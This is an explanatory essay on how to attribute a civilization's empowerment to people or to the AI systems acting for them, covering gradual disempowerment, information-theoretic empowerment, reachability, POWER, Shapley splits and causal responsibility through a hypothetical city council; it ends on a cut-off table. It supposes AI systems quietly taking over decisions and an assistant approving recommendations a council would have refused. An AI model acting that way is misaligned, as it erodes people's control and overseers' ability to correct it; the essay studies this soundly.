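# Attributing a Civilization's Empowerment to Its People or to the AI Systems Acting for Them

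## How can a civilization gain options while its people lose control?

In artificial intelligence research, an agent's *empowerment* is how much its choice of actions can change the future. The idea was first applied to single agents, such as animals and robots. More recently, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposed that AI systems should aim to keep people empowered, which requires working out how much power people have. This gets hard once people act through AI systems. If a society can do far more than before because its AI systems can, it is unclear how much of the gain belongs to the people and how much to the systems.

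### A city that does more and decides less

In a hypothetical mid-sized city with an elected council, the planning office could until recently draw up only two schemes for a vacant site, the city's buyers knew a few dozen suppliers, and research meant hiring a consultant. AI systems now do all this work. They design and test schemes for every site in the city, negotiate with thousands of suppliers, and run their own studies to predict which water mains will burst next. The city finishes projects that it could not have attempted ten years ago.

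Council meetings have changed too. Members used to argue over the schemes and send the planners back to redraw them. Now they have two evenings to consider three hundred items, each presented as a single recommendation with a price and a summary, and they approve them. The council still has all its legal powers, but councillors' choices determine less and less of what happens in the city.

Governments are building parts of this invented city. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The first batch included agents for procurement and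 tax auditing, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). In September 2026, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council used an AI platform for the first time to analyse proposals before its meetings and to prepare summaries, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

American cities have gone less far. Denver's council approved a five-year contract, worth about $4.6 million, for software that checks building plans. Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* found officials in several cities who want to leave final decisions to human reviewers. In Gulf News' *AI Everything Abu Dhabi*, an Abu Dhabi official said much the same about decisions where accountability or fairness matters most. None of this is evidence that a council has lost control,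 since councils have always read summaries that somebody else wrote.

### The basic terms

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open, because the corkscrew adds to what they could do. An agent's empowerment covers the differences it could both make and perceive, whether or not it ever makes them. A city council that approves every recommendation may therefore have plenty of empowerment, as long as rejecting one would have changed something. Its votes alone don't show whether that is the case.

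*Reachability* concerns which future states can be brought about, no matter who does it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to discourage an AI system from doing needless damage. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room puts every future with that vase intact out of reach. In the city, an AI system that finds a cheap way to clean the soil of an old railway yard makes housing there reachable, even if no councillor ever gets to choose housing. Heitzig and Potham observe that measures of this kind describe what an AI agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what people are able to do.

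In this literature, a *policy* is the rule by which a person or an AI system chooses actions in each situation. "Approve the recommendation unless residents complain" is a policy, and so is whatever rule the planning system follows when the council rejects a scheme. What the council can achieve depends heavily on the system's policy, because a refusal has little effect if the system resubmits the same scheme next month under another name.

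*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes *delegation* as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. A request can prescribe each step, or it can name a broad objective and let the AI system choose its own sub-tasks. The AI system decides whatever the instruction leaves open, and that part of the decision is its *discretion*.

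AI agents can't avoid using some discretion. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves out nearly everything that matters, so the agent has to interpret it, as a human agent would. Writing down more principles helps, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explains that somebody must still exercise discretion whenever two principles conflict or none settles the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this discretion to that of judges, which legal theorists have long wanted to structure and keep open to scrutiny.

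In the railway yard example, suppose the planning system can deliver eight schemes, four of them mainly housing and four mainly parkland. The council instructs it to build housing, and the system chooses which of the four housing schemes to build. The old planning office could deliver only two schemes, and the council chose between them. The city now has four times as many options, but the council still has only two, housing or parkland, even though the system followed its instruction.

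### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how this could go wrong for a whole civilization. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even while every individual AI system follows its instructions. It would not require a coordinated betrayal by AI systems or a jump in their abilities, which cause a sudden loss of control in most scenarios of AI catastrophe.

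Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also serve human interests because they cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues call this second mechanism implicit alignment, and they think it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen these systems run without it.

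Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output, and labor has received a share of about 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because somebody wants her work. If AI systems do the work instead, money stops going mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats the population it recruits from risks having its forces refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated police and military units would remove that risk. David Duvenaud, who helped develop the thesis, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Culture has also depended on people, because stories and beliefs have needed human minds to carry them, and an idea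 that ruined the community that held it tended to disappear with it. Once AI systems write, select and eventually consume much of what circulates, a harmful idea can survive the damage it does to its human audience.

For states, the nearest thing to a test of this thesis is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to illustrate their claim that governments grow more autonomous from their citizens as they need them less. The case is suggestive but imperfect, because an oil state still needs human clerks and soldiers, while the thesis extrapolates to a condition that no society has been in.

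People can lose control without anyone making a foolish decision. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge of everything would lose ground to those that do not, and the same logic applies to individuals. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which a person who delegates a task practises it less, gets worse at it and then has a better reason to delegate it next time. Each decision to delegate makes sense given the person's abilities at the time. The city's planners could keep delegating in this way until none of them can draw up a scheme. The paper also acknowledges that delegation may help a person become a better supervisor, so the decline is only a tendency, and a city could use training to counter it.

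### How a loss in one domain spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which the economy, culture and the state check one another can also carry influence that is bad for people. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can do the same, and each success brings in more money to spend on further influence.

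Their subtler argument is that repairing one part of society can weaken people's control over another. If AI takes most jobs, the state might tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. People could buy things again, but they would depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Taxpayers once had leverage over governments, and now the state would have leverage over them. Everything would depend on the state behaving well, at a time when it has its own reasons to need people less. Letting governments police AI-made culture has a similar drawback, because it gives them a say in how citizens understand the world.

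Kulveit and colleagues trace influence in every direction among the economy, culture and the state, and give none of them priority. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the other two. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this large claim. The order still matters for measurement, because if people lost control of culture first, they would keep voting and buying exactly as they wished, but what they wished for would have changed.

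The mechanism shows how losses could compound, but it doesn't show how strong the links are, and the same links could also carry a recovery. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted AI progress for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the harm would lie in permanently losing the means to revise arrangements, not in AI doing work that people used to do. By that standard, a council that lets AI do its planning has only delegated the work if it could take it back next year.

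### Capacity, control and welfare

Debates about this subject often make little progress because people confuse three quantities: the civilization's capacity (what it can do), people's control (what they can make it do), and their welfare (how well they fare). In the invented city, capacity grew while the council lost control. Either one can also move in the opposite direction from welfare.

A civilization's capacity can rise while its people's welfare falls. In his conversation with Wiblin, Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. Industry made the country far richer, but as far as he understands the history, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Most people don't regret that loss because so many others gained, but in the analogy humanity as a whole is in the aristocrats'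 position. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI-driven industries could bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even while the economy is booming by every usual statistic.

Control can rise while capacity falls. If the city required a human planner to draw up every scheme and defend it before the council, members could debate the schemes again, but the city would build less. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI influence will often sacrifice value, and add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. The city would be constantly tempted to get round its rule if a neighbouring city had no such rule.

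People's welfare can rise while their control falls, and this may be the hardest case for them to notice. Duvenaud expects a possibly long period in which people enjoy cheap goods and luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them and they have very little say in its direction. Politicians who become what he calls passthroughs for AI advice might even represent their voters better in the short run. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative piece set around 2049, imagines elections going ahead as usual while representatives ratify recommendations from the AI systems that now hold power.

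Satisfaction figures would not reveal a loss of control. WAM's *Department of Government Enablement records landmark year under AI-native vision* (2026) reports, using the government's own figures, that Abu Dhabi's government app resolves 95% of requests through AI and has a user satisfaction rate of 92.5%. People evidently like the service, but the satisfaction rate doesn't measure whether they could get a different one if they wanted it.

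All three quantities can also rise together. A council that used AI to understand all eight schemes for the railway yard before picking one would have more control than it ever had under the old planning office. Kulveit and colleagues list indicators that might track human influence but leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them.

In one version of the city, the council studies the eight schemes and chooses one, and the AI system builds it. In another, the AI system chooses a scheme and would build it whatever the council said, and the council votes yes. Both cities have the same eight schemes within reach, and they may end up with the same homes and equally pleased residents. If we treat the council and its AI systems as one agent and count the different futures that agent could bring about, we get the same answer for both cities. This raises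 the questions of whose option it is when an AI system acts for people, and whether a measure would detect a change in the answer.

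## Whose options do the standard measures of empowerment count?

To calculate an agent's empowerment, a researcher varies the agent's actions, lets the rest of the world respond as it normally would, and works out how much the future changes. The result depends on what the researcher counts as part of the agent. This is obvious for a robot alone in a maze, but when a city council acts through AI systems, whether those systems count as part of the council can determine the result.

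### A city with sixteen plans

Suppose the council has to choose a ten-year plan for the city. Before it delegates anything, its own planners can reliably carry out whichever of four different plans it picks. A reliable choice among k futures gives log₂ k bits of empowerment, so the council has 2 bits.

AI systems then take over the planning. People and AI systems together can now bring about sixteen different futures, including the original four, and a reliable choice among sixteen is worth 4 bits. How much of that choice the council has depends on the terms on which it delegates:

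- In the *obedient case*, the council can order any of the sixteen plans, and the AI system carries out the plan it ordered. The council has 4 bits.
- In the *discretion case*, the council can only choose between two broad mandates, growth and conservation. Eight plans fall under each mandate, and the AI system picks one of the eight. The council has 1 bit.

The AI system follows its instructions in both cases, and the city can build the same things. In both, the city has four times as many options as it had before delegation. But the council's own options have doubled in the obedient case and halved in the discretion case. A useful measure of people's control should give different results for the two cases.

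### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, looked for one quantity behind many familiar advantages. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money has more opportunities, and a good Othello player tries to keep many moves available. Counting an agent's possible actions doesn't measure this quantity, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results at different times.

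Their solution comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts an action in at one end and reads the consequences through its sensors at the other. The more the consequences reveal about which action the agent took, the more influence the agent had. *Mutual information* captures this:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

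Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is what its sensors register n steps later. The agent takes action a with probability p(a). The probability of result s after that action is p(s | a), and p(s) is the probability of s averaged over all the actions. The sum runs over every pair of action and result.

The same quantity equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is our uncertainty about the result before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the two terms as requiring that an agent be able to reach a diverse set of states and that its actions have predictable outcomes.

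Empowerment is the largest value that mutual information can take when we are free to choose how often the agent takes each action:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*. Because it is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do, whatever it usually does. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which have the same effect. If the agent acts at random, it almost never takes the exceptional action, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The channel capacity is one bit, because the maximum is reached when the agent takes the exceptional action half the time. A council with ninety-nine ways of approving a plan and one way of stopping it would also score one bit.

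When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable histories the agent can produce, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The council's 2 bits and 4 bits come from this formula.

The agent's own senses determine which outcomes count as distinguishable. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. They don't count this as control if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly. They deliberately leave out how much influence an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view" of the world.

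### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues, whose robot should cross the room without breaking the vase, needed a number for how easily the robot could still get from one state of the world to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

Here π is the agent's policy, N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a state that takes longer to reach scores lower. If γ equals 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y that any policy can achieve.

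Their penalty for side effects, *relative reachability*, compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. It measures how much less reachable each possible state is than it would be from the baseline, then averages these losses, counting any gain as zero. A robot that breaks a hundred vases therefore receives a larger penalty than one that breaks a single vase, while a simpler penalty based only on getting back to the baseline would be the same for both.

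The policy in this formula belongs to the AI agent. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The person is part of the environment, along with the belt, and the formula never varies what the person does.

### Average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied whether an intelligent agent would tend to gain power whatever its goals happened to be. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they represent a goal as a reward function r, which assigns a number to every state of the world. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

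POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, r) − r(s) ]

V(s, r) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect under the reward function r from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. E averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

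If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. By the same reasoning, an agent that can settle in any of k states has a POWER of k/(k + 1). If the council can order any of its plans, its POWER is therefore 0.80 with four plans and 0.94 with sixteen. The number of bits doubles over the same range, but POWER rises slowly because the best of sixteen draws is usually not much better than the best of four.

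A state's POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only rewarded state is the one in which the agent can do nothing further, that state has the highest POWER. Their theorems address this by showing that certain states have more POWER than others under most distributions. Anyone who applies POWER to a civilization would still have to decide which goals to average over.

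### Where the agent ends

All three formulas contain a maximum over the agent's behaviour, so anyone using them has to decide whose behaviour that is. In the original model of empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues divide the world into a sensor, an actuator (whatever the agent acts with) and the rest of the system. They allow the actuator to stand for many actuators combined. The mathematics works equally well whether we count the planning software among the council's actuators or in the rest of the system.

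If we draw the boundary around people and AI systems together, we get the joint total. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) defines this quantity for groups of artificial agents:

joint empowerment = max over all agents' policies of I(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ; S)

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions of the n agents, and the maximum is taken with all of them free to vary at once. The paper uses this measure because it takes less computation than calculating every agent's influence on every other, and describes it as the group's empowerment "if seen as a single organism". It is an upper bound on any one member's empowerment, so the joint total can never be lower than the people's own figure, but it can rise while theirs falls.

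The joint total doesn't depend on who chose, so the railway yard had the same total whether the council picked the scheme or merely approved it. That is fine if we want to know what the civilization can do, and the joint total may be exactly what we need to judge whether it could, for example, deflect an asteroid.

The alternative is to draw the boundary around people and put the AI systems in their environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this for one human and one robot. They replace the world's ordinary response to an action with one that already includes the robot's behaviour:

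p(s′ | s, h) = Σ π(b | s) p(s′ | s, h, b)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, h is the human's action, and π(b | s) is the probability that the robot takes action b. The sum runs over every action the robot might take, so the robot becomes part of how the world reacts to the human, like gravity or the weather. Channel capacity is then calculated with only the human's actions free to vary. The human can also watch events and adjust along the way, as a council would over ten years, whereas Klyubin and colleagues fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Allowing adjustment can raise the capacity but never lower it.

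Under this boundary, people get credit for all the help an obedient AI system gives them. In the obedient case the council scores 4 bits, even though its own planners may be able to carry out only four plans, with the AI system carrying out the rest. This score depends on the AI system's policy, as does goal-attainment power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably.

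In the discretion case the council scores 1 bit, however the AI system chooses a plan. If the system always picks one particular plan under each mandate, only two futures can happen, and the council decides which. H(S) is then 1 bit and H(S | A) is zero, so the difference is 1 bit. If the system instead picks at random among the eight plans, all sixteen futures can happen and H(S) is 4 bits, but 3 bits of uncertainty remain once the council has given its mandate, so the difference is still 1 bit. Either way, the council contributes only the choice of mandate, which someone could work out by looking at the finished city.

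POWER does depend on how the AI system chooses. If the system has a fixed favourite plan under each mandate, the council takes the better of two draws and scores 0.67. If the system picks at random, the council can only take the better of two averages, each over eight plans, and scores about 0.56. Random selection lowers the score more because an average over eight plans is nearly always mediocre.

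| | Before delegation | Obedient case | Discretion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures that someone can bring about | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Joint total | 2 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| People's own empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER of people and AI as one agent | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| POWER of people, with AI in their environment | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 or 0.56 |

### Why reachability misses the loss

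If reachability covers everything that can happen, whoever brings it about, it is identical in the obedient and discretion cases. Relative reachability doesn't distinguish them either. If we take the city before delegation as the baseline, the penalty is zero in both cases, because the original four plans are still among the sixteen and no future has become harder to reach. Yet the council has lost half its empowerment in one of them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain accessible even when other agents provide all the access to it, so a measure based on reachability would show no change.

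Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment matters more here than which of the three formulas we pick. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability formula would separate the two cases if we applied it to the council's policies alone and left the AI system in the environment. If the system picked at random under each mandate, the council could reach each of the sixteen futures with a probability of only 1/8, whereas if the system obeyed, the council could reach any of them for certain. Used this way, the formula measures influence through people's own actions. Empowerment, in turn, misses the loss if we compute it for the council and the AI system together, just as ordinary reachability does.

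Even with the boundary around people, the result depends on which futures we count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by giving each agent a sensor that selects the parts of the future the agent cares to control. If the council's sensor recorded only whether the city had grown or conserved, the council would score 1 bit in both cases, and so would people and AI together. The figures would not show the loss because the sensor leaves out the details.

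Looking at every detail has the opposite problem, because it counts differences that nobody cares about. If the eight growth plans differ only in the colour of the lamp posts, the AI system has taken over nothing that anyone minds, but the council still scores 3 bits less than it would in the obedient case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximizes human empowerment can make this mistake, preferring an interface that gives a person influence over countless irrelevant details to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. So the drop from 4 bits to 1 matters only if the sixteen futures differ in ways that people care about, and we can't tell that from channel capacity alone.

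### Assistants that aim to empower their users

Some researchers have trained AI assistants to increase human empowerment. They treat the assistant as part of the human's environment, because they want it to make the human's actions more effective. An assistant trained to increase the combined empowerment of itself and the human could score well by becoming more capable itself and ignoring the human.

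Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, start from a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could guess where she is going and carry her there, or it could clear a path. They favour clearing the path, since it helps her wherever she wants to go. Their assistant's reward is

reward = ordinary task reward + c × human empowerment

where c sets how much weight empowerment gets. In a simulated grid, they surrounded a person with four blocks that only the assistant could move, and they compared this approach with assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. When the goal was one of just two candidates, inference succeeded every time and took fewer steps. When the assistant had to consider every space as a possible goal, it succeeded in only half the trials, sometimes because it pushed a block onto the very spot the person was trying to reach. The empowerment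 assistant succeeded in every trial, but the person took about five steps on average, compared with two or three under goal inference.

Calculating channel capacity is slow, so Du and colleagues also used a substitute, the diversity of the states people end up in. They acknowledge that it relies on low noise. In the discretion case, that condition fails if the AI system picks plans at random. The city could then end up in any of sixteen futures, so diversity is high, but most of it comes from the AI system. An estimate that leaves out H(S | A) would attribute it to the council.

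Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger environments, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They replaced the maximum with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between what the human actually does and what happens later:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

At each time t, aₜ is the human's action, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state. The average E assumes that the human and the assistant both follow their actual policies. This assumption makes the measure much easier to estimate, because a researcher can observe how people behave but not how they would behave if they used their influence fully. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on how well people do on average.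 The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state remains reachable.

Dropping the maximum makes a large difference for a council that always says yes. Its effective empowerment is zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. If a no would have stopped the plan, the original measure would still give the council at least 1 bit. A low effective figure might mean that the council's votes have no effect, or that it is satisfied with what it gets.

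Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that begins well but then builds in a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to finish the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, Empower, takes code that a programmer has written and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. It trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold.

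In a double-blind study of 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the untrained model made 333, of which they accepted 6.2%. When another language model played the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on coding problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline. These results are encouraging for a coding assistant, but all the tasks were competition-style programming problems. The results also show how much people liked the assistant and how often the code worked, rather than how much control the programmers had.

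As a shortcut, the method looks for predictable actions, which have low effective empowerment because the mutual information between an action and the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could notice when a person would predictably take some action and take it for them. This seems harmless for closing brackets in a program, but a council that has approved the last three hundred recommendations is also very predictable. An assistant built on this principle might start approving recommendations itself, including one the council would have refused.

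## Can the total be divided between people and their AI systems?

In the discretion case, the council and its AI system together have 4 bits of empowerment, while the council by itself has 1. Subtraction assigns the other 3 bits to the AI system, which is a sensible answer. In the obedient case, however, subtraction can assign all 4 bits to either side. If subtraction always worked, we could follow humanity's share of power from year to year, the way economists follow labor's share of income.

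### The chain rule

The subtraction comes from an identity in information theory called the *chain rule*:

I(H, A; S) = I(H; S) + I(A; S | H)

In the equation I(H, A; S) = I(H; S) + I(A; S | H), H is the people's choice, A is the AI system's choice and S is the outcome. The left side is how much we learn about the outcome from both choices together. On the right, I(H; S) is how much we learn from the people's choice by itself, and I(A; S | H) is how much more we learn from the AI system's choice when we already know the people's choice.

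Suppose the council tosses a coin to choose between growth and conservation, and the AI system independently draws a number from one to eight, which picks one of the eight plans under whichever mandate it receives. The mandate contributes 1 bit, as before, and the number then contributes 3 bits by settling which of the eight plans the city gets. The split is the same if we count the AI system first. The number narrows the sixteen possible plans to two, which contributes 3 bits, and the mandate contributes 1 bit by deciding between them.

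Even here, the answer depends on how we set up the calculation. If the AI system always built its favourite plan under each mandate, its choice of number would never vary. The total would be 1 bit and the AI system would get none of it, although its preferences had ruled out fourteen of the sixteen plans. The answer also depends on how we describe the AI system's action. Suppose we record the plan it builds instead of the number it draws. The city is the same, but the plan reveals the whole outcome, so the AI system gets 4 bits if we count it first and 3 if we count it second.

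### Why the order of counting matters

In the obedient case, the AI system's action is a copy of the council's order, so either one reveals the whole outcome. If the council picks one of the sixteen plans at random and we count the people first, they get all 4 bits and the AI system gets none, because its action adds no information once we know the order. If we count the AI system first, it gets all 4 bits and the people get none. The first split seems right, but the chain rule is equally valid in either order, so the mathematics doesn't favour it.

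We could always count people first, since the AI system is working for them. That would fix the obedient case but create a problem in others. Suppose the council and the AI system each set a switch to left or right, and a floodgate opens if the settings match. Call this the *two-key case*. If both set their switches at random, the gate opens half the time whatever the council does, so we learn nothing about the gate from the council's switch alone. The same is true of the AI system's switch. We need both settings to know whether the gate opens, which is 1 bit of information, so counting the council first would credit it with 0 bits and the AI system with 1.

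If we count people first in the two-key case, they get 0 bits and the AI system gets 1. If we count them second, they get the whole bit. Always counting people first therefore gives them none of the total in this case, even though the two sides have equal roles, and all of it when the AI system copies them.

### Averaging over the orders

Game theorists have a standard way of dividing a group's gains when the order matters. The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes every possible order, works out what each member adds to those already counted, and averages the results. With two parties, the people's part is

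½ × [ I(H; S) + I(H; S | A) ]

The parts always add up to the total. In the discretion case, people get 1 bit and the AI system gets 3. Each gets 2 bits in the obedient case and half a bit in the two-key case.

An equal split seems fair for the floodgate. It is harder to accept in the obedient case. There the council can order any of sixteen plans but gets 2 bits, the same as when it could order only four, so by this measure it gains nothing from perfect obedience.

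The average also changes with the number of AI systems. Suppose the council's order passes from a planning system to a design system and then to a construction system, each of which copies it faithfully. Any one of the four parties' actions reveals the whole outcome, so whichever party we count first gets all 4 bits. The council comes first in a quarter of the possible sequences, so its average falls to 1 bit. This is the same score it had in the discretion case, even though here it still decides the whole outcome.

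It might be better to base the average on what each side could achieve alone. The council's own planners can carry out four plans, which is 2 bits. If the AI system does nothing without an order, it has 0 bits alone, and the Shapley value gives the council 3 bits and the AI system 1. That looks reasonable, because the council gets credit for its planners and for half of what the two sides add by working together. But if the AI system could carry out any of the sixteen plans without being asked, it has 4 bits alone, and the council gets 1 bit and the AI system 3. The split therefore depends on what the AI system could do without orders, even though in both cases it only follows them.

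### Redundancy and synergy

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, offer a way to see where the order dependence comes from. One problem they have in mind is how two neurons, separately and together, reveal what an animal is looking at. They divide the total information into four parts. Some of it is unique to one source, and some is unique to the other. Some is *redundant*, meaning that either source would provide it. The rest is *synergistic*, meaning that it only appears when we put the two sources together. In terms of people and their AI system:

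I(H; S) = unique to people + redundant

I(A; S | H) = unique to the AI system + synergistic

The side we count first therefore gets the redundant part, and the side we count second gets the synergistic part. All 4 bits are redundant in the obedient case, while the single bit in the two-key case is synergistic.

A system can have both redundancy and synergy, but before this work researchers used a single number called co-information, which is redundancy minus synergy. As *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain and information loss* (2016) recounts, they treated the two as mutually exclusive, taking a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as a sign of synergy. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if the council and the AI system both approve it, and each approves half of all plans at random. The total is about 0.81 bits. By Williams and Beer's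 measure, about 0.31 of that is redundant, since either side's refusal settles the matter, and 0.50 is synergistic. Co-information would be about −0.19, which doesn't show how much of either is present.

Ordinary information theory gives us only three numbers for the four parts, namely the total and the information from each source alone. We therefore need a separate definition of one part, and Williams and Beer choose to define redundancy. For each possible outcome s, they work out how much information each source provides about it, keep the smaller amount, and average over all outcomes:

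redundancy = Σ p(s) × min[ I(S = s; H), I(S = s; A) ]

This gives a strange result in the discretion case. The council's mandate provides 1 bit about every plan and the AI system's number provides 3. The smaller amount is always 1, so 1 bit counts as redundant. That leaves nothing unique to the council, 2 bits unique to the AI system and 1 bit of synergy. Yet the mandate and the number are independent, so knowing that the AI system drew a six doesn't help anyone guess whether the council chose growth. The formula compares how much information the two sources provide, not whether it is the same information.

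*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the formula doesn't fully capture redundancy, and proposes a geometric alternative. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that when the two sources are independent, measures based on what they have in common can't guarantee a split without negative parts. It adds that even three sources had proved surprisingly difficult, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to divide power among a whole population and its AI systems. By 2016, the idea of separating redundancy from synergy had more support than any particular formula for doing it.

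Even a perfect formula for dividing the total would not show whether the council is in command. Suppose the AI system picks one of the sixteen plans and builds it, and the council then signs whatever the AI system picked. The order, the action and the outcome always agree, just as they do when the council gives the order first. The probabilities are identical, so the chain rule, the Shapley average of its terms and the four-part split all give the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask what would have happened if the council had chosen a different plan.

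### Degrees of causal responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from that kind of counterfactual. On the simplest view, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This works when Mr. B wins an election 6–5, because any of his six voters could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed it, so on this view nobody caused his victory.

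Their solution is to ask how many other things would have to change before a particular vote became decisive. If that number is N, the vote's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could defeat Mr. B, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, no other voter would have to switch first, so each of his voters has a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

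This measure distinguishes the two councils. If the council in command had ordered a different plan, the city would have built it, so the order has a degree of 1. If the council that signs afterwards had refused, the AI system's plan would already have been under construction. No change elsewhere would make the signature matter, so its degree is 0.

These degrees don't divide the total, though, because they needn't add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each has a degree of 1. If either alone would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/2. When the floodgate opens, the council and the AI system both have a degree of 1, since either could have kept it shut by moving a switch.

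Degrees of responsibility also don't measure how much someone had to choose from. In the discretion case, the council and the AI system each have a degree of 1 for the exact plan the city gets, even though the council chose between two mandates and the AI system chose among eight plans. The council also has a degree of 1 for the city having grown at all, while the AI system has a degree of 0.

| | Discretion case | Obedient case | Two-key case |
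|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, people counted first | 1 and 3 bits | 4 and 0 bits | 0 and 1 bits |
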